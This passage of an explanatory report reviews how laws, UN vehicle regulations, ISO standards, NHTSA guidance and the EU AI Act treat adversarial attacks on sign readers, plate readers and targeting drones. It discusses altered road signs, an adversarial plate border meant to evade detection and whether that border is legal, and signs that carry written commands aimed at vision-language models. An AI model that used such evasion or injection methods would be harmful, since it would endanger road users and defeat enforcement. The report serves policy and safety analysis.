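| Evidence besides the image | Lidar, radar, stored map | Road sensor, vehicle register, other cameras | A second sensor, if fitted |
| Time for a check | Up to a few seconds | Days for a fine, minutes for a police alert | Perhaps a second at the end |
| Fallback | Slow down, stop or hand over | Wait for a person | Break off, if still possible |
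| What an attacker gains by triggering it | Blocked traffic or a collision | Extra work for reviewers | Protection from the strike |

A weapon in its final approach may have no safe fallback. The attack drone in the earlier example dives at 25 metres per second and can make out a pattern only in the last 30 metres. Even if it could brake at 10 metres per second squared, it would need 31 metres to stop, so an alarm would come too late for it to stop. It might swerve, but then it could hit somebody else. With the link jammed, no operator could take over.

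Even if a weapon can break off its attack in time, the enemy gains a new defence, because he can set off the check instead of hiding a vehicle or pushing the tracker's box aside. If a drone used VOGUES and broke off at every alarm, an ordinary umbrella might often be enough to stop it. This would protect soldiers as well as civilians, so the army using the drone would have a strong incentive to make the check less sensitive.

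## What do laws and safety standards require of cars and traffic cameras?

Carmakers in Europe must protect their vehicles against cyberattacks, and new UN rules require developers of self-driving cars to show that the cars are safe. None of the rules discussed here expressly requires a test with altered road signs. The EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 and may not cover most plate readers. People who deceive cars or cameras may break older laws on signs and number plates. Many of those laws protect people's ability to read the sign or plate.

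### Is an altered sign a cyberattack?

In the EU and Britain, a carmaker needs official approval for each type of vehicle before selling it. UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity part of that approval. It has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*.

The current text of UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires the manufacturer to assess the risks to the vehicle, protect it against them and test the protection. The text does not settle whether the regulation applies to tape on a road sign. A manufacturer could argue that it does not, because the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components" and the tape touches no component of the car. But the risk assessment must cover "any other relevant risk" besides the threats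 on the regulation's own list, and a regulator could reply that a pattern designed to make the car's software fail is such a risk.

The list of threats does not include altered signs or adversarial examples, but two entries describe similar attacks. One is interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors", which might cover a laser aimed at a lidar. The other is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet against a sensor on the gearbox. The film that the Munich researchers stuck over a car's sensors would fit that entry fairly well. The countermeasures listed for both entries concern remote access and unauthorised access, so they would not stop the laser or the film. In such cases the manufacturer must find another suitable countermeasure.

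The list also includes spoofing, but only of messages, such as false satellite-navigation signals. The countries that apply the regulation revised its spoofing examples in 2023, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records, but the current version still does not mention signs. The listed remedy is for the car to verify that a message is authentic, which would not work for an ordinary road sign because it carries nothing a car could verify.

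Regulation 155 requires tests as well as paperwork. The approval authority tests a sample of the protections on a real vehicle, concentrating on risks that the manufacturer's assessment rated as high. If the manufacturer rated altered signs as a low risk, the authority might never test the protections against them. The regulation sets no pass mark, so each authority chooses its own minimum performance levels and shares them with the others through a database.

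### The new rules for self-driving cars

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and it binds those that apply it. A separate global technical regulation with similar content is for a wider group that includes the United States and China, but each country decides whether to adopt it. Countries normally have six months to object to a new UN regulation, so Regulation 185 was probably not yet in force in December 2026.

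The UN rules centre on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which summarised the drafts before their adoption. A regulator therefore has a good argument for including altered signs in the safety case, because a careful driver would stop at a stop sign with a few stickers on it and a car that drives past fails to meet that standard.

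However, regulators check whether the manufacturer has considered "reasonably foreseeable conditions", and a manufacturer might argue that a computer-designed pattern is not one of them. That argument has been harder to make since the sticker experiments appeared in 2017. Graffiti and stray stickers are clearly foreseeable, but tests with them would not show how the car responds to a pattern optimised to deceive it.

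According to a co-chair of the drafting group, the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests (session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Authorities may still demand demonstrations, audits or more tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). An authority could therefore ask to see a car approach an altered sign, but it does not appear to be required to.

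These rules do not cover ordinary driver assistance, including the sign displays that Wang and colleagues tested. The EU has separate rules for intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers or holds the car back when it exceeds the speed limit. Approval includes a drive on public roads to measure how reliably the system determines the limit. Regulators can therefore set a measurable test for speed-limit detection, but this one uses whatever signs are along the route.

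### Federal practice in the United States

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects afterwards. No federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in May 2026, as Inside Global Tech noted. In January, NHTSA had asked for comments on the draft global regulation. Its notice, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), explains that countries are expected to start a process for adopting such a regulation, but may decline if they give written reasons.

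In June 2026, NHTSA also published 14 final rules to delete obsolete text from its vehicle standards, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). Deleting this text neither weakens nor adds to protection against altered signs.

NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) is the clearest American text on the subject, but it is voluntary. It advises manufacturers to consider attacks on sensors and gives modified road signs as an example. It therefore treats an altered sign as a cybersecurity matter, a question Regulation 155 leaves open, but it sets no test for altered signs.

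NHTSA could also act after a problem was discovered. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet. A recall over altered signs would be harder to justify, because NHTSA would have to treat the misreading as a defect in the car even though someone had tampered with the sign.

### Two voluntary safety standards

ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing in the car is broken but its design is not good enough for the situation. A typical example is a camera misreading a sign because of low sun or snow on the sign. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, which carmakers usually handle under ISO/SAE 21434.

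This division fits altered signs poorly. ISO 21448 covers a strip of tape that blew onto a speed limit sign, but it may not cover the same strip if an attacker put it there. If the cybersecurity team considers only intrusion into the electronics, the attacker's tape may be nobody's responsibility. A sensible manufacturer would test the effect of such tape regardless of how it got there.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the component, choose suitable data and argue from evidence that the component meets those requirements. Robustness is one of the properties it discusses, so an altered sign fits more easily into this framework than into the definition in Regulation 155. But developers largely choose the tests and limits themselves, and like other ISO documents it is voluntary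 unless a law or contract requires it.

| Text | Binding? | Does it cover a sign altered outside the car? | What it sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Yes, where countries apply it | Unclear | A process, with sample tests |
| UN Regulation 185 | Yes, where countries apply it, once in force | Arguably, through the safety case | Mainly a process |
| NHTSA best practices | No | Yes, by name | Advice |
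| ISO 21448 | No | If nobody did it on purpose | A process |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Arguably, as a matter of robustness | A process |

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is more explicit, and its Article 15 mentions adversarial examples by name. The article requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. "Where appropriate", the protection must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and adversarial examples. These requirements apply whether or not the attacker has broken into the software.

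The article sets no maximum success rate for attacks. Technical standards are meant to supply such details, and the words "where appropriate" let a developer argue that a countermeasure is unnecessary. The 2026 amendment delayed these duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High Risk AI Systems*.

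Annex III of the EU AI Act does not list plate readers or speed cameras. The closest entry, as summarised by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, covers AI used as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic. Camera software that detects stopped cars so that a motorway operator can close the lane could well be a safety component, because it protects people directly. A toll camera that only identifies the payer does not seem to be one. A speed camera is harder to classify, because it protects people by deterring speeding, but misreading a plate does not immediately make the road unusable or change how safe it is.

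Annex III also lists several law-enforcement uses, such as judging how reliable evidence is or assessing the risk that somebody will offend. A plate reader that compares numbers with a list of stolen cars does neither. The biometric rules don't cover it either, because a number plate is not a feature of a person's body. But if police fed the reader's records into software that profiles suspects, that larger system could be high-risk.

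Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that even a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The wrongful stops at gunpoint in the United States would make that exemption hard to claim for live police alerts, but the exemption matters only if the list covers those alerts.

In May 2026 the Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which includes practical examples. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the guidelines will not be binding even when final, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An operator who wants to be certain whether an ordinary enforcement camera is high-risk may therefore have to wait for a court ruling.

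The Act treats AI safety components in vehicles as potentially high-risk but does not apply Article 15 to them directly. The European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Its existing approval rules for fully automated vehicles already require manufacturers to pass tests and to document that the system is free of unreasonable risks, according to the rules' preamble. A specific duty to resist adversarial examples would require a change to such rules.

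The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it sets no requirements for the targeting software in a weapon. If an army and a police force both used the same drone tracker, the exclusion would not cover the police use.

### What approval of an enforcement camera covers

An enforcement camera may also need approval as a measuring device. In Britain, courts can accept a speed or red-light camera's record as evidence only if the government has approved that type of device. Germany's national metrology institute examines each type of speed camera before the police may use it. Approval is mainly meant to ensure that the device measures correctly and that the picture shows the right vehicle.

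It is unclear whether any approval body also tries to deceive the plate reader. Such a test would matter most for average-speed cameras, which rely on the plate reader to measure speed. The most dangerous result would be a false match between two different cars, so a tester could drive two cars with similar plate numbers through the system, one with an impersonation border.

### Tampering with a sign

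Altering an official sign is an offence in many places, whether or not a machine reads it. Texas prohibits altering or damaging an official traffic-control device without authority, which would cover putting stickers on a stop sign. It also prohibits displaying an unauthorised sign that "imitates or resembles" an official one or is meant to direct traffic.

The second rule fits some appearing attacks poorly. In the survey by Ma and colleagues, most people did not see a real sign in the kind of picture that fooled the cars, so a defendant could argue that no reasonable person would think his poster resembled a road sign. The rule more clearly covers signs that give written orders to a vision-language model, because a sign reading "proceed" is an attempt to direct traffic even if it is meant for a machine.

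Under English law, interfering with traffic signs is a more serious offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison, if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. In deciding this, the court must also consider what the accused knew. Someone who had tested how a car responded to a few stickers on a stop sign could not rely on the fact that a passer-by might see no danger in them because the sign was still legible.

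### Is a border around the plate legal?

Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that SPAR, their printed border, is legal in Texas. They prioritized this question because the police may be unable to stop an attack that breaks no clear law. The only defenses would then be new legislation or better software.

They rely on two paragraphs of section 504.945 of the Texas Transportation Code. Paragraph (a)(6) prohibits a sticker, emblem or "other insignia" on a plate that interferes with its readability. They summarize paragraph (a)(7) as concerning a coating, covering or protective substance. They cite *United States v. Granado* (2002), in which a federal appeals court held that a plate frame is not an insignia. Two later rulings, *United States v. Contreras-Trevino* (2006) and *State v. Johnson* (2007), held that a frame can be illegal if it covers part of the plate's text. They conclude that neither paragraph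 applies to their border because it sits behind the plate and covers nothing.

The argument is reasonable but weaker than it looks, because paragraph (a)(7) also mentions "other material" and prohibits anything that distorts the plate's "angular visibility or detectability". A prosecutor could say that a border designed to make a detector miss the plate distorts its detectability. The defence could answer that the plate does not "have" the material, because the border is mounted behind it, and that "detectability" means detection by a person. All three rulings concern an earlier version of the section, and none was about a frame designed to deceive software.

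Florida's newer law is much less favourable to the attacker. Since October 2025 it has been a crime there to attach material "onto or around" a plate that interferes with its legibility or detectability, or with the ability to record its details. Because the law covers material "around" a plate, a defendant could not rely on the border being outside the plate itself. A defendant could still argue that the camera recorded a perfect picture and only the software failed, but the law also covers interference with detectability. The state's motor vehicle department has said that ordinary frames remain legal if they leave the number and registration sticker visible. An adversarial border also leaves them visible, so a court would have to decide whether its purpose and effect distinguish it from an ordinary frame.

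British regulations prohibit treating a number plate in a way that makes its characters harder to read or impairs a true photograph of it. Reflective sprays that white out the photograph are therefore illegal. A border designed to fool plate-reading software may be legal if it leaves the photograph sharp, because the rule mentions the camera but not the software.

Methods that use light are harder to defend legally. Texas expressly prohibits illuminated devices that interfere with a plate's readability, as Kalidasu and Ganapathy note in discussing the earlier attack by Zha and colleagues. Even if a plate border is legal, a driver who uses it to charge his tolls to somebody else may be committing fraud.

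### A shared vocabulary for attacks

NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a taxonomy called *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2), last revised in 2025. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge. An altered speed limit sign is an evasion attack in this system, and a sign bearing written commands for a vision-language model is close to what NIST calls indirect prompt injection. The document also describes known countermeasures and their limits.

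The taxonomy helps people write precise requirements. A city buying plate readers could ask for test results on physical evasion attacks by someone who owns the same camera, instead of asking for a "secure" product. But the taxonomy is voluntary. It requires no tests and sets no minimum result for products.

### What a regulator could demand

A regulator could ask for adaptive tests of the complete product, using printed patterns and, for comparison, plain stickers or borders. The results should include when a car recognised the sign and how it braked, or whether a reviewer caught a plate reader's error.

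To be 95% confident that an adversarial pattern succeeds less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 independent runs with no successes, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 5%. At five minutes a run, testing one pattern on one car takes 25 hours. A certified defence could supplement these tests, but regulators would need to check that its proof applies to the complete system.

None of the rules described here limits how often altered signs or plates may fool a system, and none requires a manufacturer to publish that rate. Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to notify the authority of every change that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance, and the authority may then demand a new test. If a software update replaces the model that reads signs, the manufacturer has to report it only if resistance to altered signs counts as cybersecurity, so a new test is not certain.
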